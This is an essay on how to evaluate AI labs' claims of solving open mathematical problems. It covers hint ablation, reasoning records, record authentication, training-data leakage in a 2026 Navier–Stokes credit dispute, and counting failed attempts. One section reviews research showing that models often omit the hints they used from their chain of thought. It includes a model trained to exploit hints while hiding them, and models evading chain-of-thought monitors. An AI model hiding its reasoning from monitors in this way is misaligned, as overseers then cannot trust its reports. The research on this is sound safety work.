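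### Removing one hint at a time

A test of this kind compares success rates with and without a hint:

1. Fix the model, harness, tools and budget.
2. Run the full prompt many times.
3. Remove one hint, leave everything else alone, and run the new version equally often. Do the same for each of the other hints. For a hint given in mid-conversation, restart from the message before it.
4. Have somebody who does not know which version produced which output count the complete proofs.

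One run of each version is nearly worthless. If the full prompt works one time in 20, a single run without the hint will probably fail whether or not the hint matters. Let p be the success rate with the hint and q the rate without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

n = 8 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

runs. When n is small, the formula is only a guide and an exact test needs several more.

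| Success with the hint | Success without it | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 17 |
| 50% | 25% | 56 |
| 10% | 5% | 440 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,760 |

To find out which parts of the cycle double cover prompt helped, one could compare the full prompt with five versions that each leave out one part: the assumption that a proof exists, the list of approaches, the list of pitfalls, the eight-hour instruction or the rule about working independently. If the full prompt worked half the time and leaving out a useful part cut that to a quarter, the test would take 336 runs, each with up to 64 agents. Making five comparisons also raises the chance that a useless part will appear to help, and a stricter threshold to allow for this would bring the total to nearly 500 runs. OpenAI could afford that more easily than a university group, and only the owner could test an unreleased model.

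Informal reruns fall well short of this standard. In pr337h4m's thread, one reader gave Price's problem to GPT-5.5 Pro and received a purported proof after 17 minutes, while another tried the same prompt on the free plan and had no success. They used different models, ran each one once and did not vary the prompt, so no one can tell from the results which of Price's words mattered.

Removing hints one at a time can miss the effect of hints that overlap. If "use flows" and "label the edges with binary strings" point to the same idea, the model may succeed when either one is removed but fail when both are. The tester should include a version with only the problem statement, then add the hints back one at a time. A model that has since learned the published proof would spoil the comparison, because it might no longer need the hints.

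## Records of the model's reasoning

The prompt shows what people told a model at the start, but a judge needs a record of the model's reasoning to learn what happened after that. Labs have released such records for only a few open-problem results, and some kinds of record are much more informative than others.

### Four kinds of record

A raw record contains everything the model wrote while it worked, in the original order. An abridged record keeps the model's own words but omits some passages. A model-written summary replaces those words with a shorter description. An account written afterwards, by a person or a model, starts from the finished proof and explains how it was reached.

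Suppose a model working on a conjecture about networks tries induction 40 times without success. It then partly recalls a lemma from an old paper, looks it up with a search tool and misapplies it. A staff member points out that the lemma needs a connected network, and an hour later the model has a proof. A raw record of the session would contain all of this. An abridged one might keep three of the failures, and a reader couldn't tell there were 37 more. A summary might read "after exploring induction, the model used a known lemma", which is true but leaves out the correction. An account written afterwards might begin with the lemma, because a clear explanation of the proof would begin there.

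| What a reader looks for | Raw record | Abridged record | Model-written summary | Account written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ends | All those the model wrote down | Some, but not how many there were | The main ones, with little detail | Those that help to explain the proof |
| Borrowed results | Every place where the model names or restates one | Only those in the remaining passages | Those the summarizer thought important | May mix sources the model used with sources found later |
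| Tool calls | All, if the log includes them | Some | Seldom individual calls | Seldom any |
| Human messages | All, if the log includes them | Some; a cut could hide one | Only if the summarizer mentions them | Depends on the author's candor |
| First appearance of the key idea | The exact place | The place, but not how long it took to get there | The rough order of events | May follow the logic of the proof instead of the order of discovery |

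The model's raw text may not be enough, because a harness can store tool calls and human messages separately. A run with many agents also has a separate record for each agent. Jiang and colleagues therefore argue for evaluating the whole workflow, with a version number for each part.

Raw records can be very untidy. Glazer, who evaluated models at the research group Epoch AI, had the records from a high-scoring benchmark run by o3-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. He described them as extremely long, with an internal dialogue in which the model caught its own errors fairly well and backtracked. Such passages are some of the best evidence that a model checks its own work, but an editor would probably cut them first to make the record readable.

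Some harnesses keep a record of failures because the agents need it. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes one that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the unit-distance problem after OpenAI had solved it, with internet access turned off. Over 15 rounds, the harness passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next and used them to choose what to try next. A claimant who published such a record would give readers a list of dead ends much shorter than the raw record of the model's reasoning. The list would still be selective, because the harness keeps what seems useful for later rounds.

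### What OpenAI has released

OpenAI has published three kinds of record with its open-problem results, none of which is a complete raw record. OpenAI (2026) released an abridged version of the model's chain of thought with the unit-distance proof in May 2026. The company said it had used a general-purpose model without a harness designed to search through proof strategies. Even so, the model's reasoning ran to hundreds of pages of logic and calculations, according to Scientific American.

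OpenAI kept the reasoning records for the ten results of August 2026 private. It published an account written afterwards, based on a model's reconstruction of how the proofs came together from those records. Willison (2026), on a blog about software and AI, called the release "a decent level of transparency" but wanted to see the prompts.

This account presented a use of the Mellin transform as an innovation, although Stephen Miller had already published it. Whoever writes an account afterwards has to decide what to call an innovation, and can get it wrong. The raw record might have shown whether the model worked the step out, treated it as standard or mentioned a source, but Miller could not see that record.

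The October collection covers 372 problems but came with summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten, including the Mahler conjectures and results on computational hardness. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it chose the ten. Leech and colleagues report that only these ten results came with prompts. They also object to OpenAI calling the summaries "reasoning traces", because the documents are compressed descriptions of the model's attempts. A reader who mistakes a summary for a trace may wrongly conclude that the model never tried an approach, or never used a paper, that the summary leaves out.

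### What mathematicians learned from the unit-distance record

Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit-distance proof, found the record of the model's reasoning "deeply interesting". In Alon and colleagues, he noted that the model devoted a large majority of its reasoning to trying to build a counterexample, although most experts believed Erdős's conjecture was true. He took this as a sign of some combination of good intuition, willingness to try approaches that seemed unlikely to work, and a tendency to attempt constructions.

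The proof doesn't show this, because it contains only the counterexample. This also bears on how much help the model had. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's staff asked the model whether Erdős was right. If the unpublished prompt was that neutral, the model chose the unpopular direction itself. But a prompt that asked for a counterexample would have produced a similar record, so a judge needs both the prompt and the record. An abridged record also makes any statement about what the model did most of the time less reliable, because the proportions depend on what the editor cut.

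The record also showed the mathematicians roughly how the search went. Shankar describes the model as moving quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then working quite methodically once it reached the crucial one. He places that moment in a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that". Alon and colleagues also quote a passage about points whose coordinates are algebraic numbers (solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients). The best arrangements can always have such coordinates, but the polynomials may have enormous degree. The model wrote that this might be a source of counterexamples as well as an annoyance, and added, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

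These passages show why it takes mathematical judgment to find the key idea in the record. The proof requires both using number fields and letting their degree grow while the primes involved stay fixed. A reader who thinks the first step was harder may pick an earlier passage than one who thinks the second was. With the record, they can at least point to particular paragraphs when they disagree.

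Victor Wang also used the record as evidence that the model had probably drawn on the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. But the record doesn't explain all of the model's choices. The model built its tower of number fields in steps of degree three, although steps of degree two are slightly simpler to write down. Alon and colleagues found one line in the record about possible "nuisances" with degree two, but they still describe the reason for the choice as unclear. The model may have rejected degree two because of a real difficulty, or because of a possible problem that it never checked.

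### Why a record may not show what caused an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Choosing each token takes a lot of numerical calculation, none of which appears in the record. The text still affects what comes next, because the model uses it to work through intermediate steps. But the hidden calculation can also determine the model's approach before the model writes down a plausible reason that played no part in the choice.

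Timothy Gowers raises a similar possibility in the paper by Alon and colleagues. He saw no obvious sign in the record that the model searched through possible ideas much less efficiently than people do, but he added that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each step the model wrote down. If so, the search was larger than it appears from the record.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether two models' reasoning mentioned what had influenced their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought a particular answer was correct. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the researchers inferred that it had used the hint. They then checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

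The hints that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used appeared in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and those that DeepSeek R1 used appeared 39% of the time. Both rates were lower on the harder of two sets of questions. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model during training for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six setups they appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

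Other researchers replied that these hints were too easy to use. A model can copy an answer from a hint in one step, without needing to write about it. The evaluation organization METR (2025) ran similar tests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, with clues that a model could use only after working something out. The model's written reasoning almost always included this work, with three clear exceptions in many thousands of trials.

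Two more studies from 2025 support this reply. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models could hide their reasoning on difficult tasks only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The Anthropic team, by contrast, had found that reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted a hint than when it mentioned one. Length alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is informative. It matters more whether the model had to write down the relevant step to use it.

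A model can't produce a long proof in one hidden step, so a raw record of its reasoning should show most of the calculations and many of the dead ends. Recalling an idea from the training data takes much less reasoning, so the record may not show where the idea came from. For example, the model could write "try a tower of number fields" without any sign that the suggestion came from a paper.

A record is therefore stronger evidence of how a model developed an idea than of where the idea came from. If a model names a paper and uses its theorem, a judge can be fairly confident that it borrowed the theorem. If it names no paper, the judge learns much less. Suppose the judge starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model drew on a certain paper. Suppose also that the model would mention the paper 25% of the time if it had used it, and never otherwise. Finding no mention lowers the chance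 only to

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%.

The 25% figure comes from multiple-choice questions and a model now well out of date, so it cannot be applied directly to a modern proof. But the calculation shows why a record that never mentions an earlier paper cannot rule out that the model learned from it.

Someone with access to the model could test more directly whether a passage in its reasoning led to the key idea by removing that passage and rerunning the model. If the idea returns just as often, the model probably did not need the passage.

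### How to show that a record is genuine

A reader also needs to know that the model produced the record and that nobody removed anything inconvenient from it. Three common methods can help, each addressing a different risk.

A lab could publish a cryptographic hash of the model's reasoning record on the day a run ends, then release the record itself months later. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one comma gives a different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly make a second file that matches the first. Anyone could therefore recompute the hash and confirm that the file had not changed since the hash was published. This would be most useful for records released long after the event, as IBM's logs for its chess computer Deep Blue were.

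The hash does not show that the file was complete and accurate when it was hashed. A lab could delete a human hint before computing the hash, or publish hashes for twenty runs and later release only the most impressive run. If the lab hashes each entry together with the previous entry's hash and publishes the final hash, outsiders can detect later deletions from the middle of the log, but not messages that were never logged.

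Hashes can also make an abridged record more trustworthy. The lab divides the raw record into numbered pages, hashes each page and publishes a single hash of the list of page hashes. When it releases a selection of pages, it includes the hashes of those it is withholding. Readers can confirm that the published pages belong to the original record and see how many are missing and where. They still have to trust the lab's reasons for withholding the missing pages.

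A timestamp from an independent service shows that a file with a certain hash existed by a certain date. That can settle whether a lab had an argument before a competitor published it. It doesn't show when the lab first had the argument, who thought of it or whether the model wrote the file. To show that a run did not happen earlier than claimed, the lab can put an unpredictable public number in the prompt, such as that morning's output from a random-number service. Any reply that uses the number must have been written after the number was published.

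A lab that creates its own log could tidy the entries before hashing them. A third-party custodian, perhaps a university or an evaluation organization, could prevent this by receiving each entry as the harness produces it. The custodian could also compare a published summary with the full record without making the record public, which would help when prompts contain other people's unpublished ideas.

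A custodian sees only what passes through the connection it monitors. A staff member could test hints in an earlier, unrecorded run and put the best one into the official prompt. The custodian must also be independent and know how the run worked. Even with the o3-mini records, Glazer could not tell why OpenAI's reported scores were so much higher than Epoch's. He listed extra computing, tool use, a harness and voting among several answers as possible explanations.

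None of these methods shows that the reasoning in the record caused the answer. A complete record with an accurate timestamp can still contain the model's misleading explanation.

### Reading a record that no person could finish

A person could read the unit-distance record's hundreds of pages in a few days, but records from other runs can be far longer. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort produced about 130 billion tokens, or 97.5 billion words at 0.75 words a token. Reading that many words at 250 a minute would take about 740 years without a break.

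The records of more ordinary results are also too long for most referees to read in full. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the average result in the October collection took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, which would take between 50 and 1,000 hours to read at the same speed.

One solution is to read a random sample. The Navier–Stokes record would divide into 130 million passages of 1,000 tokens, each taking three minutes to read. A reader could finish 300 passages in 15 hours. If none contained a human message, the reader could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all passages do.

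But 1% of 130 million is 1.3 million passages, and a single hint can supply the main idea of a proof. The chance that a sample of 300 includes one particular passage is about 1 in 430,000. Sampling works well for estimating how often common things occur, such as how much of a run the agents spent on counterexamples, but it is nearly useless for ruling out one decisive intervention.

Searchable logs make rare events much easier to find, provided the harness labels each entry by type. A judge could then pull up and read every human message, web search and downloaded document. They could also find where each important lemma in the finished proof first appears and read what came just before it. In a run with thousands of agents, the log must also include times and message links, so that the judge can see whether an agent found a lemma itself or received it from another agent.

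Searching a model's reasoning for exact words can miss the first appearance of an idea. The model may describe a construction in plain terms long before it uses the standard name, or write an equation in different notation. The first match for a lemma's final name therefore gives only the latest possible date for the idea's first appearance.

Another language model can read the whole record and search it by meaning. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, one pass through 130 billion tokens would cost $130,000, which is a lot for a mathematics department but little for a large AI company. The auditing model could flag possible hints, borrowed results and early versions of the key idea, and give the exact location of each so that people can check it.

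People would still have a lot to read. If the auditing model wrongly flagged one passage in 1,000, it would produce 130,000 false alarms, and checking them at three minutes each would take 6,500 hours. A second pass could rank or group the flags, but it might also discard a correct one.

Auditors can measure how much the auditing model misses by inserting, say, 100 human hints into a copy of the record, some obvious and some subtle, without telling the people who run the audit where they are. If the model finds 95, it probably finds most hints of that sort, but the result is less informative about other kinds of hints. Using models from several companies would help, since a model from the lab that made the claim may have the same blind spots as the one that produced the record.

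## Tools, training data and the Navier–Stokes dispute

A model can use an idea without citing its source, so a judge also has to ask what the model could have learned from before or during the run. This question led to a public dispute in September 2026. Two mathematicians who had spent about a year working on a problem with AI tools, including OpenAI's, learned that OpenAI had solved a more famous, closely related problem.

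### How an idea can reach a model

An answer, or the key idea behind one, can reach a model by at least six routes.

| Route | How the idea gets in | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | An agent opens a page that contains it | A log of every query and page, with the date of any stored copy |
| Files and prompts | Staff attach a paper or name a method | Every prompt and file, with dates |
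| Other agents | One agent finds the idea and passes it on | Messages with sender, recipient and time |
| Training on published work | The model learns from a paper before the run | The training cutoff and a search of the training data |
| Training on user data | The company trains on chats in which users developed unpublished ideas | Account settings, data-processing records and a search of the data |
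| Staff who heard a rumor | People learn that a solution exists, or how it works, and steer the model accordingly | Staff messages and a dated account of decisions |

A harness can log the searches, files and messages in a run, but that log doesn't include what the model learned in training. Training makes small changes to the numbers that determine what the model writes, without recording which document caused each change. A company may remove names and account details from conversations before training on them. This protects the user's identity, but any proof strategy the user described remains in the training data.

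Even a rumor with very little information may lead a company to spend millions of dollars on a problem, if it convinces the company that the problem is within reach. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this with computer security, where a rumor of an unpatched bug can now be enough for someone to set agents searching until they find it. A log of the model's work would not show the rumor's influence, because the rumor affects people before they type anything.

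### The problem and the published strategy

The Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as gravity. If ν is zero, these become the Euler equations. The question for both is whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit within a finite time.

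The Clay Mathematics Institute's official wording allows four answers. In versions A and B, solutions stay smooth forever, A in infinite space and B in a space that repeats periodically. In versions C and D, blowup can happen in those same two settings, and the equations may include a smooth outside force.

Without the condition on the force, blowup would be easy to arrange. One could substitute any flow that blows up into the equation and define f as whatever is left over, but that f would usually blow up too. The hard part is finding a flow for which the other terms become enormous but cancel so precisely that f is smooth.

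Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had published most of a strategy for doing this, while most specialists were using computer simulations to look for blowup. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a cascade that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough. Both AI-assisted efforts of 2026 found ways to keep the combined force smooth.

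| Result | Viscosity | Outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, by 2023 | None | Rough |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge, August 2026 | None | Smooth |
| OpenAI on Euler, September 2026 | None | None |
| OpenAI on Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Yes | Smooth |

### The two efforts

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who later released the Riemann hypothesis proof. Buckmaster describes their work as a personal collaboration independent of their employers. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. Progress was slow for most of the year. On 15 August they obtained blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and by 22 August they had verified it in Lean. They intended to spend more time making the proof readable.

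OpenAI gives its account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard that somebody had resolved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The rumor was wrong, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with a smooth force, which is not one of the seven. OpenAI nevertheless set its model to work on all the Millennium problems still open and a few others, some of them easier.

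The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet. Staff divided them into groups and gave each group a different version of a problem. On Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove versions A and B while others worked on C and D. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blowup with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It used Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. When a further trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

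The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once. They finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean.

| | Navier–Stokes | All problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Output tokens | 130 billion | 300 billion |
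| Cost at Astra's public price | $6.5 million | $15 million |

The total in the bottom row is Willison's estimate, and the Navier–Stokes figure is the cost of 130 billion tokens at the same price. OpenAI's own cost may have been quite different because it used an unreleased model on its own computers. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put that cost at several million dollars.

The Euler run took about 50 of the 88 hours, so OpenAI can hardly have decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes before 3 September, which left the agents at most about 38 hours for it. Buckmaster says that on 3 September he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that the rumor might be about him and that he and Alpöge would soon post work they were confident in. His email didn't name the problem or the method, though anyone could have looked up his field. He says the mathematician replied that day, asking for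 details so that they could avoid competing and offering computing power. OpenAI doesn't mention this exchange in its announcement and says it approached the pair after finishing the verification on 6 September.

Buckmaster and Alpöge published their papers shortly before midnight on 7 September, earlier than they had planned. Buckmaster apologized for the quality of the papers and called one of them "AI slop". OpenAI announced its proof about 12 hours later.

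On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled". The institute said its rules set out how to evaluate a solution and assign credit, in a process that is deliberately unhurried. According to Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026), those rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

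The Clay Mathematics Institute had made no award by 4 December, when its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) said the institute was still following how mathematicians' understanding of the proof developed. Neither statement mentions training data. The theorem is proved, so the dispute is about who should get credit and where the model's ideas came from.

### Buckmaster's questions and OpenAI's answers

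Buckmaster and OpenAI agree on more than the headlines suggested. The table sets their accounts side by side.

| Issue | Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI started | In the few days before the calls of 6 September, after information about the pair's work had reached the company | On 1 September, after hearing the rumor |
| Access to the drafts | Asked whether the model could see the pair's Codex sessions; was told it did not look up user data | Neither staff nor agents saw the work before its release, and nobody accessed specific user data |
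| Training on the drafts | Asked again about training and got no answer | Unlikely to have helped, but the company cannot rule it out |
| Why the forced version | Almost nobody else was pursuing it, and a model would not reach it in days from the problem statement | Separate groups of agents received all four official versions |
| Human input | OpenAI first described it as very small; it then emerged that a whole team had been involved | Staff chose problems, moved agents and combined insights |

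Both sides therefore accept that news of the pair's work prompted OpenAI's effort. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and "were curious if ours could do it too," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

They disagree about what else reached OpenAI. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Buckmaster alleges the company learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Bubeck replied, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." If that is true, it rules out the most direct way for staff to have passed on the method, but not a rumor that included the word "forced". Such a rumor would have told OpenAI little, because its agents were already working on all four versions,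 though it could have affected how staff divided the computing power.

OpenAI's answer on user data has a similar gap. The company denies that any employee opened the users' files, which would leave a trace in an access log. On training, it wrote only that it could not "rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. OpenAI did not admit to training on the drafts, and Buckmaster has said he doesn't know whether it did and is accusing nobody.

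Whether the drafts could have entered OpenAI's training data depends partly on Buckmaster and Alpöge's account types and settings. Axios reports that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Popular AI adds that the rules for personal accounts also cover Codex, and that OpenAI excludes data sent through its API by default. Buckmaster says he paid OpenAI from his research funds, but that doesn't show which rules applied. He and Alpöge could document their account types and settings without OpenAI's help. If those settings excluded training throughout the project, the drafts would be much less likely to have entered the training data this way.

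The drafts could have been in the training data, but the dates do not prove that they were. The pair verified their Euler proof six days before OpenAI says it began training the new model, and the agents later switched to a version with more training. A single cutoff date would not settle the question, because training can use many kinds of data, and the latest published text in that data may be months older than the latest user conversation.

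Andreas Thom had already raised the same issue about the non-sofic group that OpenAI's Astra constructed in August. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he and a colleague had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT. He asked OpenAI whether those chats had entered its training data and whether the model could access them while it worked. By his account, Mark Sellke of OpenAI replied in one line that this had not happened. After reading the more cautious Navier–Stokes statement, Thom called that answer unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. OpenAI had not publicly responded by 10 September.

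Thom turned off training in his settings on 29 June, but that did not cover his earlier chats. He was surprised that Astra took the same route he had, since most researchers favored another. But the main ideas on that route were already in papers from 2016 and 2019, the second of which he co-wrote. Astra could therefore have followed it without access to his chats, and Thom does not claim to have proof that it had access. He wants OpenAI to explain the basis for its denial.

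### How similar the proofs are

Altman wrote that the two approaches "appear to be different", and OpenAI's announcement says the proofs differ significantly. Scientific American reports that Bubeck described the model's Euler solution as using totally different means from the pair's, but that the model's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method.

Such a similarity is weak evidence that the drafts leaked, because both efforts could draw on the same published papers. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof strategy as closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI cites. The agents could also read a cached copy of the internet. That access weakens Buckmaster's argument that a model would not have found the forced approach in a few days, because the model had more than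 the problem statement to work from.

A closer comparison would focus on what nobody had published before September 2026, above all the step that keeps the force smooth. If both proofs handle that step in the same way, leakage becomes more plausible, although two teams that need the same cancellation may well find the same trick independently. Arbitrary choices found in both the drafts and the model's early attempts would be stronger evidence, such as an odd constant, an unnecessary lemma or a mistake.

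OpenAI's Euler result is evidence against simple copying. It needs no outside force, which makes it stronger in that respect than the pair's result, because zero counts as a perfectly smooth force. The pair had not solved the full Navier–Stokes problem either. They believed they had a blowup for an easier version with weaker friction, but its Lean verification wasn't finished. So their drafts could not have contained a finished proof of either OpenAI theorem, but they could have supplied a technique. Because OpenAI gave the Euler solution to the Navier–Stokes agents, an auditor would have to trace the origins of both proofs.

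Nearly everyone involved credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the strategy. In Quanta Magazine, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. OpenAI recognizes Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority for the result on the Euler equations with a smooth force, but claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

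The dispute over credit also concerned OpenAI's conduct in calls on 6 September. OpenAI says it offered a simultaneous release and a joint announcement that recognized the pair's priority. Buckmaster says one proposal was for him to write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge, whom Bubeck wanted to exclude because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. According to Axios, Buckmaster also alleges that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Buckmaster's account, if accurate, reflects badly on OpenAI but is not evidence that the model used his drafts.

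### Evidence that could settle the open points

The next table lists records that would help, including the dated prompts and training data that Woit asked for in *A Modest Proposal*. It also lists what OpenAI provided in its announcement.

| Record | What it could settle | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prompts, including those Codex wrote | Whether staff suggested a method, and when | A description; the company says it offered to show the pair all the prompts |
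| Staff messages about the rumor | Whether the rumor included the problem or method | The date, and that it concerned two Millennium problems |
| Logs of web, file and user-data access | Whether an agent or employee opened the drafts | A denial, without logs |
| Training cutoffs for each version of the model | Whether the drafts could have entered training | The date training began, and that it was continuing |
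| A search of the training data for the drafts | Whether they did enter | Nothing |
| An independent auditor's report | Whether the other records are complete | Nothing |

OpenAI's offer to show Buckmaster and Alpöge the prompts was a real concession, but other mathematicians cannot judge the prompts from either side's description and would need to see them published. Buckmaster says he saw one prompt during the calls, which turned out to have been written by Codex. No independent investigation appears to have reported its findings by early December 2026. The most specific public answer on training is still OpenAI's statement that it cannot rule out an indirect effect of user data.

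An auditor searching the training data for traces of the drafts could start with strings of a dozen or so words that occur in the drafts but in no public paper, then look for the same formulas in different notation. The search should also include data that OpenAI derived from conversations, such as summaries or practice problems written by another model, because a draft could have influenced training through these even if its original wording had disappeared.

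Finding a draft would show that the model was exposed to it, not that the model used it. OpenAI could test whether the model used the draft if it had kept a version from before the exposure. If the earlier version found the same proof with the same prompts and computing power, the draft would not have been necessary. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the later version had also received other training.

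A cheaper test looks for traces of memorized text. For each passage, the auditor calculates

S = (log P_after − log P_before) / n,

where P_after and P_before are the probabilities that the later and earlier versions of the model assign to the passage, and n is its number of tokens. More training usually makes all mathematical writing somewhat more predictable to a model. The auditor therefore compares S for the drafts with S for similar passages that the same authors wrote too late to be in the training data. A much higher score for the drafts would suggest that the later version had trained on them. A similar score would not clear the company, because a model can learn a technique without remembering the words.

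Researchers can also mark their drafts in advance by giving an unimportant lemma a random 12-digit label, then later asking a new model to fill in the label. A single guess has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, so a correct answer would be very strong evidence that the model had been exposed to the label. A wrong answer would be weak evidence that it had not, since models don't retain most of what appears only once in their training data, and a filter might have removed long numbers.

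Only OpenAI can run most of these tests, and it has an interest in the outcome. An auditor would need access to OpenAI's data and the pair's unpublished drafts, and would have to keep both confidential. The auditor should also be independent of Anthropic, which employs Alpöge and competes with OpenAI.

### Google's co-scientist and the bacterial hypothesis

An earlier case from biology raised the same suspicion. In February 2025 Google announced AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini model that proposes and ranks scientific hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had tried it on a question that his team had answered in unpublished laboratory work. In two days the system produced a top-ranked hypothesis that matched the team's answer. Penadés asked Google whether the company had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

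The question concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like particles. Each particle has a head, which holds the DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and largely determines which species the particle can enter. Penadés's team had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in different species and wanted to know how they got there. cf-PICIs can reach different species because they make their own heads and take tails from various viruses, including viruses that infect other species.

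Much of this was already in print. In 2023 the team had published a paper in *Cell Host & Microbe* whose title states that these elements steal only the tails of viruses to spread. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the researchers had given this paper to the system. The question put to the system included the fact that the same elements occurred in several species. The system still had to propose that the stolen tails could come from viruses of different species, which would explain why the elements were so widespread. Penadés agreed that the pieces had all been published separately and credited the system with putting them together.

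That step was still useful, and the system ranked it above its other suggestions. But the system proposed a hypothesis, while the scientists had also spent years testing it with experiments. News reports that the AI had solved in two days what took scientists a decade were therefore comparing different work.

Outsiders could work out where most of the hypothesis came from because Penadés's team had described what it gave the system and the 2023 paper was public. They could see, without searching Google's training data, that the model had received the idea of stolen tails directly. In the Navier–Stokes case, they can compare OpenAI's proof with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, but not with the drafts that Buckmaster and Alpöge put into Codex.

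## Failed attempts and how problems were chosen

Even a complete record of one successful run leaves out the runs that failed. The failures don't affect whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to predict how the system will do on another problem needs to count them.

### What one success shows

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

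1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A system that succeeds once in 100 tries on average therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. The table also shows the chance for two other systems.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

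A company with any of these systems could announce the same single proof. Knowing the number of tries helps, but one success gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. One success in 300 tries is compatible with a rate from about 0.01% to 1.8%, at the 95% confidence level.

How the claimant divided the attempts among problems also matters. Suppose two systems each make ten attempts at each of 100 problems, and both succeed in 10% of their attempts. The first system solves the same ten problems every time and never solves the other 90. The second has a 10% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, so it solves about 65 of them at least once. A mathematician who can pay for ten attempts at a hard problem would much rather have the second system, but the success rate per attempt is the same for both.

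Before October 2026, OpenAI published very little that outsiders could use to count failed attempts. The company found the unit-distance disproof in May while evaluating an unreleased model on open problems. In August it called its ten results "a selection". It said each cost less than $2,000, but Willison noted that it had not said how many other problems had used up $2,000 without being solved. If there were 90, each of the ten solutions cost up to $20,000 when the failures are included.

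### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI was more open about the number of problems in its October collection. According to the company's repository notes, as summarized by Chen (2026) in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 open problems during evaluation. It published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related theorems. People who speak of 372 solved problems are counting these families.

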